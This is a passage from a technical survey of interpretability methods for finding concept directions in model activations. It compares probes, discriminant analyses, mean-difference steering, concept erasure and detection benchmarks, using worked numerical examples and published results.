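Researchers often train a classifier instead of computing a formula. A one-vs-rest probe is a linear classifier for the target against all the negatives pooled under one label. It produces one direction, as Fisher's discriminant does. A softmax probe learns a weight vector $w_c$, called a row, and an offset $b_c$ for every class at once. It turns the scores into probabilities:

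$$P(c\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot h+b_c)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k\cdot h+b_k)}$$

Adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't determine the direction of a single row. Centering, which subtracts the average row $\bar w$ from each row, removes this ambiguity.

The rows have a simple form if every class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance $\Sigma_W$. By Bayes' rule, $w_c=\Sigma_W^{-1}\mu_c$ up to the shared vector, so

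$$w_t-w_j=\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_t-\mu_j),\qquad w_t-\bar w=\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_t-\mu_G)$$

The difference between two rows is the best direction for separating those two classes. A centered row is the joint mean contrast, corrected for the spread within classes. This correction is weaker than the one in the pooled Fisher discriminant, because $\Sigma_W$ excludes the scatter between the negatives.

In the example, $\Sigma_W$ is the identity matrix, so the centered row for contentment is parallel to (2.5, −0.5), the direction that ranks elation first. The softmax probe classifies both class means correctly because it compares the rows. If the three classes are equally common, an average elation text scores 4 on the contentment row (with its offset) and 5 on the elation row, while an average contentment text scores 2 on the contentment row and 1 on the elation row. A researcher who uses the contentment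 row alone as a detector loses this comparison, and the probe's accuracy doesn't measure how well the row works by itself.

One can also write down exactly what a detector for the target should compute. Let $\pi_c$ be the frequency of class $c$, and let $m_j(h)$ be the log-likelihood ratio of the target against negative class $j$:

$$m_j(h)=\log\frac{p(h\mid t)}{p(h\mid j)}$$

The probability that $h$ belongs to any negative class is the sum of the separate probabilities. Dividing this sum by the target's probability and taking the negative logarithm gives the log-odds of the target against the rest:

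$$\log\frac{P(t\mid h)}{P(\text{rest}\mid h)}=-\log\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_t}\,e^{-m_j(h)}$$

If a text clearly doesn't belong to a negative class, that class has a large $m_j$ and adds almost nothing to the sum, so the result depends almost entirely on the nearest negatives. At the mean of contentment, $m_j$ is 18 for grief and 1 for elation. If half of all texts show contentment and a quarter each show grief and elation, the log-odds are 1.69, and leaving grief out changes them by less than a ten-millionth. The sum works like a soft version of taking the smallest $m_j$, while the joint mean contrast averages the pairwise scores.

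With equal covariances, each $m_j$ changes linearly with $h$, but the log-odds do not. They rise fastest in the direction

$$\sum_{j\neq t}r_j(h)\,\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_t-\mu_j)$$

where $r_j(h)$ is the probability that $h$ belongs to class $j$, given that it belongs to a negative class. Near contentment almost all the weight is on elation, and the direction is close to (−1, −1). Near grief it is close to (6, 0). No single direction can reproduce log-odds whose steepest slope turns like this. One direction is enough only if all the pairwise discriminants are parallel and point the same way, as they would if the target lay at one end of a line of classes.

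The direction of a one-vs-rest probe is therefore a compromise that depends on how the researcher fits the probe. In Fisher's discriminant, every negative text affects the mean and the covariance, however far it is from the boundary. A logistic probe, the usual kind of trained one-vs-rest probe, changes very little in response to texts it already classifies confidently, so its direction depends more on the negatives near the boundary.

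Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tried both one-vs-rest and softmax probes on a task with many neighboring classes. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long sequences of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 and a mean between 300 and 700, in steps of 50. The probes had to identify the mean from the model's activations. The researchers found the one-vs-rest probes "less efficient to separate a specific class from all others", so they used a softmax probe. Its accuracy on test data rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. They give no accuracy for the one-vs-rest probes, so the size of the difference is unknown.

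The arrangement of the classes probably explains this. The activations form a curve, with the class for 500 between those for 450 and 550. In the simplest case, three classes lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a straight line. The middle class has negatives on both sides, so no threshold on the line can isolate it, and its joint mean contrast is the zero vector. A softmax probe with rows −1, 0 and 1 and suitable offsets still identifies all three classes, so a class can be easy to recognize without a direction of its own. In the model, the curve bends through many dimensions, which gives a middle class some direction, but a one-vs-rest probe can use only the bend.

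Pairwise directions also have limits on such a curve. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish 300 from 350, and its accuracy on other neighboring pairs fell as they moved farther along the curve.

### Negatives on every side of the target

Researchers in face verification met the same problem earlier. Their systems have to distinguish one person from everyone else, and everyone else may lie in any direction from that person. Class-specific discriminant analysis replaces the single direction with a subspace of several directions, which form the columns of a matrix $W$. It measures all scatter from the target's mean:

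$$\max_W\;\frac{\operatorname{tr}(W^\top S_nW)}{\operatorname{tr}(W^\top S_pW)},\qquad S_n=\sum_{i\in\text{neg}}(h_i-\mu_t)(h_i-\mu_t)^\top$$

The matrix $S_p$ is the same sum over the target's examples, and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the scatter along the chosen directions. The method chooses a subspace where the target's examples lie close to their mean and the negatives lie far from it in any direction. It ranks new examples by their distance from the target's mean. *Multilinear Class-Specific Discriminant Analysis* (2017) describes the method as one-versus-rest, with a separate subspace for each class, and notes that it assumes the target forms a single cluster.

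This method puts the scatter between negative classes in the numerator, as separation from the target, whereas Fisher's criterion puts it in the denominator, as noise. In the emotion example, the method's first axis is (1, 0.03), almost pure pleasantness, which Fisher's discriminant down-weights heavily. On this axis, grief lies 6 units to one side of contentment and elation 1 unit to the other, so both can be told apart from contentment by their distance from its center. But the axis isn't a concept direction, because moving along it leads toward elation one way and toward grief the other. A researcher therefore can't steer toward contentment by always adding the same vector.

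The original method also treats the negatives as a single group. If the negative texts vary much more in topic than the target texts do, that variation counts as distance from the target and biases the subspace toward topic, even if topic has nothing to do with the concept. Iosifidis (2018), in *Probabilistic Class-Specific Discriminant Analysis*, instead models the negatives as clusters, each with a Gaussian distribution around its own center. Because the negatives carry only one label, he finds the clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. The method then looks for a subspace where the cluster centers are far from the target's mean and both the target and each cluster are compact, so the spread within a cluster is now in the denominator of the ratio being maximized instead of the numerator.

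The two older methods correspond to the largest and smallest numbers of clusters. If every negative example is its own cluster, there is no spread within clusters, and the result is the original class-specific method. Raitoharju and Iosifidis show that a single cluster gives two-class discriminant analysis, with the scatter between negatives back in the denominator. Intermediate numbers allow the negatives to have some structure without treating every example as a class.

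Clustering usually made results worse in Iosifidis's tests on eight collections of images, mostly faces, with each class in turn as the target. A single cluster ranked test images better on six of the eight collections than 5, 10, 15 or 20 clusters, with the number chosen by cross-validation. Using several clusters lowered average precision most on the two smallest collections, from 0.91 to 0.76 on one with 210 images and from 0.66 to 0.42 on one with 245. It gave small gains on Yale faces and on Caltech101, a collection of 102 object classes. Iosifidis suggests that these two collections are more heterogeneous than the others.

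Raitoharju and Iosifidis report much larger gains. Their clustered method reached an average precision of 0.98 on one set of faces and 0.91 on another, compared with 0.57 and 0.72 for the original class-specific method. But a regression-based variant without clustering scored 0.99 and 0.91 on the same sets, and their cross-validation could choose a single cluster, so the improvement may not come from finding groups among the negatives. Both studies used image data after a nonlinear transformation, and neither tested language-model activations. A researcher who has labels for the negative classes can use them instead of k-means and avoid its errors.

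### Arguments for plain means

Fisher's discriminant is designed for telling texts apart, not for steering. The direction (3.25, −5.75) points mostly downward, although contentment lies only slightly below the average of its negatives. It is a filter for reading a concept, and it differs from the pattern by which activations change when the concept is present. Two arguments favor the plain mean difference for steering, but both make assumptions that are less plausible when the negatives are mixed.

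Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of activations, one positive ($h_+$) and one negative ($h_-$). They ask which constant vector $v$ moves the negatives closest to their positive partners on average:

$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+-h_--v\rVert^2$$

The best vector is the mean of the differences, because the mean minimizes average squared distance. The theorem requires only that the averages be finite, so it also holds when the negatives come from several classes. The best vector is then the target mean minus the pooled mean of the negatives.

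But the theorem guarantees a good result only on average. In the example, the average grief text needs a shift of (6, 0) to reach contentment, and the average elation text needs (−1, −1). The optimal constant vector is (2.5, −0.5), which takes grief to (−1.5, −0.5) and elation to (5.5, 0.5), each 3.5 units from contentment. The average squared distance between class means falls from 19 to 12.5, as the theorem predicts, but elation has moved farther from contentment, since it started only 1.4 units away. Im and Li illustrate their argument with an ideal case in which the same vector separates every pair, which can't happen when the negative classes have different means.

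The theorem also assumes that squared distance in activation space is the right quantity to minimize. Sarfati and colleagues found a case where moving activations in a straight line works poorly. They added half the difference between the class means for 300 and 700 to activations from the 300 class, hoping for a predicted distribution centered at 500. The predictions shifted but became far too spread out, because the straight line between the two classes leaves the curve on which the activations lie.

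Im and Li also compared the mean difference with three other steering vectors on seven behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. One came from a trained classifier and two from principal component analysis, which finds the axes of greatest variation. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference gave the highest probability of the desired answer for all seven behaviors. In open-ended answers, it was best for four behaviors and the classifier's vector for the other three. For corrigibility, the classifier's vector changed the rating by 7.58 points and the mean difference by 2.28.

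These results are weaker evidence about direction than they appear. For corrigibility, the classifier and the mean difference gave similar directions, but the classifier's vector was much shorter. On the multiple-choice questions, Im and Li tried multipliers only up to 3, so a short vector could have performed worse because of its length alone. Every behavior also had only one opposite, so the experiment did not include mixed negatives.

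One of their further tests bears on the choice of negatives. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviors, by 44 percentage points for corrigibility, while adding the classifier's vector raised it for all seven. The mean difference is optimal for moving activations that start where the negatives are, so a joint contrast is optimal for starting points that match the whole mixture of negatives. However, the text someone wants to steer may come from one of those classes or from none.

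EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes a different argument, which doesn't require knowing how the model reads the concept. Suppose that some later part of the network computes a linear score $\beta\cdot h$ for the concept, with $\beta$ unknown. Assume only that this score, with an offset, predicts the labels better than always giving the same answer. With $\delta$ as the difference between the two class means, it follows for the usual loss functions that

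$$\beta\cdot\delta>0$$

Adding $\delta$ to an activation therefore always raises the score. Any other direction has a component perpendicular to $\delta$, and some permitted $\beta$ could have a large enough component opposite to it that adding the vector lowers the score. The mean difference is the best choice in the worst case, although the guaranteed increase may be arbitrarily small.

With mixed negatives the word "labels" matters, because $\delta$ is safe only for scores that predict the pooled label. Imagine that the model distinguishes contentment from elation by the score $\beta=(-1,-1)$, which is the right direction for that pair. Its dot product with the joint mean contrast is

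$$(-1,-1)\cdot(2.5,-0.5)=-2$$

Adding the joint contrast lowers this score, so that part of the model represents the text as more like elation. This is consistent with the theorem, because a score that separates contentment from elation but places grief on the wrong side predicts "contentment or not" no better than a constant, and the theorem's assumption excludes such scores. The guarantee holds for a model that uses the researcher's pooled category, but a model may well use finer ones.

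The same limit applies to erasure, the removal of a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can detect it. EleutherAI cites a result from LEACE, an erasure method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. Under that result, neutralizing the mean-difference direction is necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly available information about a two-class concept.

If the two classes are contentment and everything else, erasure removes only that distinction. Removing (2.5, −0.5) from the example with a linear map leaves a single axis at right angles to it, on which contentment lies exactly midway between grief and elation. No linear classifier can then separate contentment from the pooled rest better than a constant guess. But a classifier for contentment against elation alone, with equal numbers of each, is still right 72% of the time, compared with 76% before the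 erasure. Its accuracy drops only slightly because the joint direction contained little of what distinguishes those two classes.

In a second post, EleutherAI covers erasure when every example's label is known. The method shifts each class by a constant so that the mean of the target equals the mean of the rest. In the example, this increases the distance between contentment and elation from 1.4 to 3.5 units, making them easier to tell apart. EleutherAI warns of a related effect, where a neural network trained on the erased activations often extracts the concept better than one trained on the originals.

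The post also covers more than two classes. Erasing the full set of class labels requires removing the difference between each class and all the others pooled, not just the target's difference. Hiding contentment from grief and from elation separately therefore requires removing both dimensions of this two-dimensional example.

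## Tests with a known direction and with redrawn examples

The example with contentment, grief and elation specifies the class means, so anyone can check a direction against them, but nobody knows the true direction for joy in a real network. Some researchers therefore add a concept to the data, such as a timestamp on a photograph, and measure how the activations change. Others draw new examples of the same kind, recompute the direction, and measure how far it has moved.

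### Filters and patterns

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues distinguished between filters and patterns in brain imaging, where a classifier predicts a mental state from many sensors at once. The classifier's weights form a filter, which combines the sensors' signals to predict the state as well as possible. A pattern describes how the signals change when the state is present. A sensor that records only background noise isn't part of the pattern, but it can have a large weight in the filter because subtracting its signal removes the same noise from the other sensors.

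Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this distinction to concept directions in image classifiers. Let $a_i$ be the activation for image $i$, and let the label $t_i$ be $+1$ if the image shows the concept and $-1$ if it doesn't. A filter predicts the labels from the activations, here with a penalty $\lambda$ on long vectors:

$$\min_{h,\,b}\;\sum_i\big(t_i-h\cdot a_i-b\big)^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2$$

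A pattern predicts the activations from the labels:

$$\min_{h,\,b}\;\sum_i\lVert a_i-t_i\,h-b\rVert^2$$

The pattern, unlike a filter such as Fisher's discriminant, is the covariance between activations and labels divided by the variance of the labels. With two label values, this is half the difference between the two means, $(\mu_+-\mu_-)/2$, whatever the share of positives. Because $\mu_-$ is the mean of all the negatives together, the pattern vector points in the same direction as the joint mean contrast when there are several equally large negative classes.

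Other references correspond to other ways of coding the labels. Suppose a regression has a separate coefficient for every emotion. If sadness is the baseline, the coefficient for joy is $\mu_{\text{joy}}-\mu_{\text{sad}}$. If the coefficients must sum to zero, it is $\mu_{\text{joy}}-\mu_G$. Both vectors are patterns, but the first describes a change from sadness to joy and the second a change from $\mu_G$ to joy.

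Pahde and colleagues illustrate the difference in two dimensions, with the concept on the horizontal axis and extra noise along a slanted line. The filter turns away from the horizontal axis, while the pattern vector stays on it. For example, suppose that the concept adds (1, 0) to an activation, that Gaussian background noise has variance 0.25 in every direction, and that further noise with variance 1 runs along the diagonal (0.71, −0.71). The filter, Fisher's discriminant, is then proportional to (0.6, 0.4), which is 34 degrees away from the true direction. Yet a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it 86% of the time on the filter and 79% of the time on the true direction, because tilting the vector loses some of the signal but avoids more of the noise.

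### Images with an inserted concept

For their main test, Pahde and colleagues prepared three sets of images. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin lesions. In a collection of hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, they brightened 20% of the images in one group. The third set consists of synthetic birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a particular beak, with all other parts chosen at random. Representing the inserted concept helps a network trained on these images to predict the class.

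The researchers then made pairs of images with and without the concept and used the change in activation as the true direction. They measured alignment as the average cosine between this change and the extracted vector. They measured separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC), the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

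In the VGG16 network, pattern vectors aligned better with the true direction than filters from a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. This held at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets, although the filters separated the images better. For the timestamp, the largest entries of the pattern vector belonged to neurons that respond to timestamps, whereas the filter also relied on neurons that respond to other things. Rescaling the activations brought the filters closer to the true direction, but not as close as the pattern vectors.

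The test somewhat favors the pattern vector because the test's "true direction" is the change in activation when the concept appears. A difference of means estimates that change, while a filter isn't meant to. The results support using a difference of means to describe or imitate the concept's effect on activations, and a filter to detect the concept. They don't show which direction the rest of the network uses.

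Even a concept inserted into an image needs a reference. For a timestamp, the same image without one is a neutral reference. A bird has to have some beak, so Pahde and colleagues replaced the class-defining beak with a random one. Averaged over many birds, the true direction is therefore the defining beak minus a mixture of beaks, much like a joint contrast. If they had always used the same replacement, the true direction would have been different.

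### High accuracy without the concept

A timestamp has little to do with the rest of the picture, but real concepts tend to appear in typical contexts. Pictures of horses often show grass, fences and riders, which a classifier can use to find horses. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a probe can be without any examples of its concept.

The experiment used 148 kinds of objects and the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each object, such as a horse, an ordinary probe was first trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without. This probe was then run on more images without horses, some of which it wrongly classified as horses. A second probe was trained to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives, so none of its training images contained a horse.

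On new images, half of which contained the object, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the probes trained on false positives were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62. The cosine between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that share a context, was 0.44. Accuracy on the training images was even less informative, because the probes separated those images perfectly for all 148 objects. They could do so because the activations have far more entries than there were training images.

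Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. The experiment shows that a vector can score well without being trained on the concept, so high accuracy isn't evidence that a probe has found it. But the cosine of 0.62 is weaker evidence for the conclusion about ordinary probes, because the first probe selected the training images for the second. Suppose the first probe had found exactly the right direction for horses, and some images without horses scored high on it by chance. Those images would differ from the other negatives along that direction, so the second probe would partly recover it. The selection would then produce a high cosine without any reliance on context.

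Using a pattern vector instead of a probe doesn't solve this problem. The noise in the two-dimensional example was unrelated to the label, but grass is more common in pictures of horses than in random pictures, so the difference of means includes grass too. Using pictures of fields without horses as negatives would remove most of the grass component.

### Redrawing the random negatives

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much a concept vector changes with each new draw of random negatives. They covered logistic regression, SVMs, the difference of means, and concept activation regions, which replace the direction with a curved boundary. They kept the $n$ examples of the concept fixed and varied the number $N$ of random examples, since labelled examples are scarce and random ones are easy to collect.

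The result is easiest to derive for the difference of means. With the positives fixed, only the mean of the negatives changes between draws, and the variance of a mean of $N$ independent examples is $1/N$ times the variance of one example. Adding this up over all the entries of the vector gives

$$\text{total variance}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_R}{N}$$

where $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance matrix of the random examples. Ten times as many random examples reduce the variance tenfold and the typical error about threefold. For logistic regression and SVMs, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance also falls as $1/N$ when $N$ is large enough, under some further assumptions.

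In their experiments, they raised $N$ from 10 to 300 for models of images, text, tables, and images combined with text. They then fitted curves of the form $a/N+b$, where $b$ is the part of the variance that doesn't fall as $N$ grows. At one layer of ResNet-50, the fits for three visual textures were:

| Method | Fitted variance | Share due to the constant at $N=300$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | $7.24/N+0.011$ | 31% |
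| Concept activation regions | $3.30/N+0.023$ | 67% |
| Logistic regression | $7.71/N+0.100$ | 80% |
| SVM | $3.01/N+0.488$ | 98% |

The $1/N$ rule fits the difference of means best. For the SVM, nearly all the variance at 300 examples comes from the fit's constant term, so according to the fit, more examples would barely reduce the variance at this layer. The theorem applies in the limit of large $N$, and 300 examples may be far from that limit in a layer with hundreds of thousands of entries.

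Even when the concept vector is stable, the influence score computed from it can vary. This score, from Kim and colleagues, is the share of images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the network's score for a class. For some images the effect is close to zero, and a slightly different vector can change its sign. This is why Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the influence score often stopped falling as $N$ grew. Averaging the score over $s$ independent runs divides its variance by $s$, which supports Kim and colleagues' practice of repeating the procedure. If the goal is the vector itself, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as possible.

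More random examples can't remove the noise from the positives, though. If a researcher draws both sets anew, the total variance of the difference of means is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_R}{N}$$

with $\Sigma_t$ as the covariance matrix of the target class. Suppose that both groups vary equally and each has 50 examples. Raising the number of negatives from 50 to 300 lowers the variance by 42%, and even infinitely many negatives would lower it by only half. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of positives and found that using more of them generally made the vectors more stable.

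A stability test that keeps the same positives also overstates how stable the direction is. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) kept the same 60 images of each of 48 textures and redrew the 60 random images 30 times. Their method subtracts the mean of all the images from the mean of the concept images, which gives the same direction as the difference of means. Across eight networks, the average cosine between the method's vectors from different draws ranged from 0.60 to 0.83. For SVM vectors, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.45 in the seven networks where the calculation finished within the time limit.

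The two methods were about equally accurate at recognizing the textures, and the average cosines between their vectors ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Redrawing the random images therefore changed the SVM vector more than switching to the other method did. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute part of this instability to randomness in training the SVM. In Wenkmann and Garreau's tests on tabular data, however, changing the random starting point made hardly any difference.

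Reusing the same positives raises the cosine between vectors, because every vector then contains the same noise from those positives. To estimate the effect, suppose that the positives and negatives contribute equal noise and that the noise in one draw is perpendicular to the noise in another. If the cosine between two vectors is $c$ when only the negatives are redrawn, it drops to $2c-1$ when the positives are redrawn too. A cosine of 0.8 would become 0.6, and 0.6 would become 0.2. The real drop for textures is probably smaller, because images of one texture tend to vary less than random photographs.

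Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested how many images are needed. In three networks, accuracy remained high with more than 60 images, so they recommend at least 60 per concept. Using more random sets made the accuracy less variable but barely changed its average. However, these tests measured accuracy, and the cosines between 0.60 and 0.83 also come from sets of 60, so 60 images may be enough to recognize a texture but too few to determine its direction precisely.

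### Accuracy before direction

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured both on a much larger scale. They built Feature Stories, a dataset of about two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they wrote a sentence or two describing the contrast. Two language models produced 1,000 stories for each concept and 1,000 for its opposite, in five languages and ten genres. Each time, a model first invented a shared setup and then wrote one story for the concept and one for its opposite, so the characters and the plot largely match.

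Each direction is the average activation on the concept's stories minus the average activation on the opposite's stories. The stability test used separate samples of stories for both the concept and its opposite. The ranges in the table cover the medians for three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

| Stories per pole | Sampling | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between independent vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
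| 8 | Poles sampled separately | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | Poles sampled separately | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | Matched stories kept together | – | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 | Matched stories kept together | – | 0.994–0.995 |

With 8 stories per pole, the vectors already classify most new stories correctly, although two of them have less in common than their shared label suggests. Each vector is the true difference $\delta$ plus noise, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise in one sample is almost perpendicular to both $\delta$ and the noise in another. The expected cosine between two vectors with $N$ stories per pole is therefore about

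$$\frac{1}{1+q/N}$$

where $q/N$ is the squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of $\delta$. The cosine of each vector with $\delta$ is the square root of this number. At 8 stories it is between 0.62 and 0.69, so the vectors are closer to the true difference than to each other. Noise spread over thousands of directions also changes the ranking of new stories relatively little, which explains the high AUROC.

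The cosines at 8 stories imply a $q$ between 9 and 12.5. With those values, the formula predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, which matches the observed range. At 250 stories it predicts 0.95 to 0.97, lower than the measured values, probably because the larger samples kept matched stories together, so the noise from the shared setup cancelled. Without matching, a cosine of 0.99 would take roughly 1,000 stories per pole, about four times as many.

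Some pairs need far more stories than others. In all three models, egoism against altruism, truthfulness against lying, and loyalty against betrayal were among the 5% of pairs that needed the most stories to reach a stable direction. Scherbakov and colleagues found that pairs need more stories when the stories for the two poles use similar words. The similarity of word frequencies alone predicted the ranking of the pairs with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.65. So a vector may be highly reproducible because the stories for the two poles use different words, even if the researcher didn't want to capture vocabulary.

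### New draws and new kinds of negatives

A direction can be robust in two ways. It is stable under resampling if new examples of the same kind give nearly the same vector. It is stable under replacement if a different kind of reference gives nearly the same vector, for instance neutral texts instead of texts with the opposite concept. As the number of examples grows, the vector approaches $\mu_t-\mu_R$, where $\mu_R$ is the mean of the chosen reference. More examples reduce the noise, but they don't make $\mu_R$ the same for different kinds of reference.

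In Feature Stories, Scherbakov and colleagues split the stories at random into two halves of 500 per pole, and the two vectors had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. When each half came from a different story-writing model, the cosine fell to about 0.87. The number of stories was the same, so almost all of the drop comes from the change of writer. Leaving out a language gave a cosine of about 0.95, and leaving out a genre gave about 0.92. The AUROC on the omitted stories was at least 0.993 in every case, so classification alone would not have revealed the change in direction.

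In these comparisons, both the target stories and the negatives changed, but the negatives still showed the same opposite. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found that vectors for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different image datasets. Changing the dataset also changes both the target examples and the negatives. In the comparison of references for depression, only the reference changed, and the share of the mean difference that carried over to new topics still varied widely.

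Scherbakov and colleagues conclude from this dependence that the pair defines the direction, because one concept can have several opposites and each gives a different vector. They therefore prefer a named opposite to the joint reference of Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who subtracted the mean of all other emotions. They argue that if most of the other emotions are negative, the vector for calm largely measures positive against negative feeling and captures little of the difference between calm and anxious. What the vector measures also changes with the list of emotions. Separately written texts add differences in topic and style, whereas the paired stories Scherbakov and colleagues use share a setup.

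The objection about positive and negative feeling is only partly convincing. Suppose calm is one of three positive emotions on a list of twelve and the other nine are negative. The joint contrast then keeps $9/11$, or 82%, of the difference between what the positive emotions share and what the negative ones share. Calm minus anxious keeps all of it, since anxiety is a negative emotion. The pair's advantage is in arousal. Calm and anxiety are opposites in arousal, so subtracting one from the other adds up their differences, while averaging over many emotions may dilute them.

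The other objections don't apply only to joint contrasts. Pairwise and joint directions both depend on which classes are chosen for comparison, although a single opposite is easier to name in a label. Examples can also be matched across many classes. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* uses six emotional variants of every scenario, so a joint contrast over them also cancels much of the shared topic.

Under simple assumptions, the joint contrast is actually more stable under replacement. Take class parts that are equally long and perpendicular, and replace every negative class with a new one. The two joint contrasts share the target's part and nothing else, so their cosine is

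$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{K-1}}=\frac{K-1}{K}$$

With a single reference class, $K$ is 2 and the cosine is 0.5, even with unlimited text. With ten negative classes, it is 0.91. The calculation matters for vectors labelled simply "calm", but a researcher who wants to measure calm against its opposite, anxiety, has no reason to replace anxiety with boredom.

High agreement between two sets of negatives doesn't prove that the direction is right, because both sets may share the same bias. If the class parts of all the negatives, old and new, have a cosine of 0.3 with one another, the two joint contrasts with ten negatives each agree at 0.95, but each has a cosine of only 0.85 with the target's own part, down from 0.95 for unrelated negatives. Subtracting the same shared component raises the agreement between the two vectors but makes both less accurate. Replacing one list of unpleasant emotions with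 another is therefore a weaker test than replacing it with neutral or pleasant texts.

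## Detection experiments and confusable negatives

A direction can stay the same each time the examples are resampled and still misclassify one kind of negative as the concept. Detection experiments could reveal this, but many of them combine the results for all the negatives into one score.

### What a single AUROC hides

The AUROC compares random positives with random negatives. Drawing a random negative amounts to drawing a class first and then a text from that class, so the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

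$$\text{AUROC}=\sum_{j\neq t}q_j\,\text{AUROC}_j$$

Here $q_j$ is the share of class $j$ among the negatives, and $\text{AUROC}_j$ compares the target with class $j$ alone. Suppose there are ten equally common negative classes. If a direction separates the target perfectly from nine of them and performs at chance on the tenth, the overall AUROC is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0.5=0.95$. If every text in the tenth class outscores every target text, the overall AUROC is still 0.90. If the direction performs at chance on the tenth class but that class makes up only 1% of the negatives, the overall AUROC is 0.995.

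Choosing a threshold doesn't help. Suppose the tenth class has the same distribution of scores as the target. A threshold that accepts 90% of the target texts then also accepts 90% of the tenth class. Those texts are only 9% of all the negatives, so a detector that rejects the other nine classes completely still rejects 91% of the negatives overall.

The alternative is to compute an AUROC for each negative class separately. For contentment, grief and elation, the margins computed earlier give the following values, if the noise is Gaussian:

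| Direction | Against grief | Against elation | Overall, equal shares | Overall, 90% grief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from grief | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Difference from elation | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Joint mean contrast | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Equal margins | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

When most of the test texts are grief texts, the joint mean contrast has an overall AUROC of 0.93, even though a random elation text outscores a random contentment text 71% of the time. The direction with equal margins has an overall AUROC of only 0.73, but its lowest score against any one negative class is higher than the other directions' lowest scores. The better choice depends on the texts the detector will be used on. A researcher who expects almost no elation texts can reasonably accept the joint contrast, but needs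 the separate score for each negative class to make that decision.

Reporting only the lowest score can also mislead, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If ten classes all have a true AUROC of 0.95 and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02, the lowest estimate will be about 0.92 on average. Finding the worst class on one set of texts and measuring its AUROC on another removes this bias.

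### Ambiguous words in AxBench

Wu and colleagues trained the AxBench detectors with ordinary negatives and tested them with ordinary and confusable ones. They used 500 concepts, with 72 positive and 72 negative training texts for each.

All the concepts share one set of negatives, so the directions include a difference in genre. GPT-4o mini assigned each concept to text, code or math, and the positive examples are responses to instructions from that genre only. The negatives are 70% text, 15% code and 15% math. The direction for a code concept therefore contains 85% of the average difference between responses about code and responses about anything else. For a text concept, the share is 30%. If the ordinary test negatives have the same mix, a detector that recognized only code would reach an AUROC of $0.85+0.15\times0.5=0.925$ against them on a code concept.

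The confusable negatives, which the paper calls hard negatives, are a more demanding test. For each concept, a language model lists related phrases, keeps those with more than one meaning, and picks a meaning for each that doesn't express the concept. It then writes responses that use the phrase in that sense. If the concept were riverbanks, a hard negative might mention a savings bank.

These examples test whether a direction responds to more than a word, but not whether it distinguishes related concepts. Elation, for example, is a confusable negative for contentment because the feelings are similar, even though no ambiguous word is involved.

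The detection test covered two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models. The table gives mean AUROCs over the concepts:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

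Wu and colleagues found no significant difference among the first two methods and their own, ReFT-r1. ReFT-r1 trains one vector for both detection and steering, and it averaged 0.938. The classifier in the last row uses only word counts, not the model's activations. It scores within 0.03 of the best method, so a classifier can solve most of this test from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical biases in text that language models write.

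The main results combine ordinary and hard negatives in one AUROC. The weighted average gives a lower limit for the hard ones. If a share $q$ of the negatives is hard and the direction separates all the ordinary ones perfectly, the AUROC against the hard negatives is

$$1-\frac{1-0.942}{q}$$

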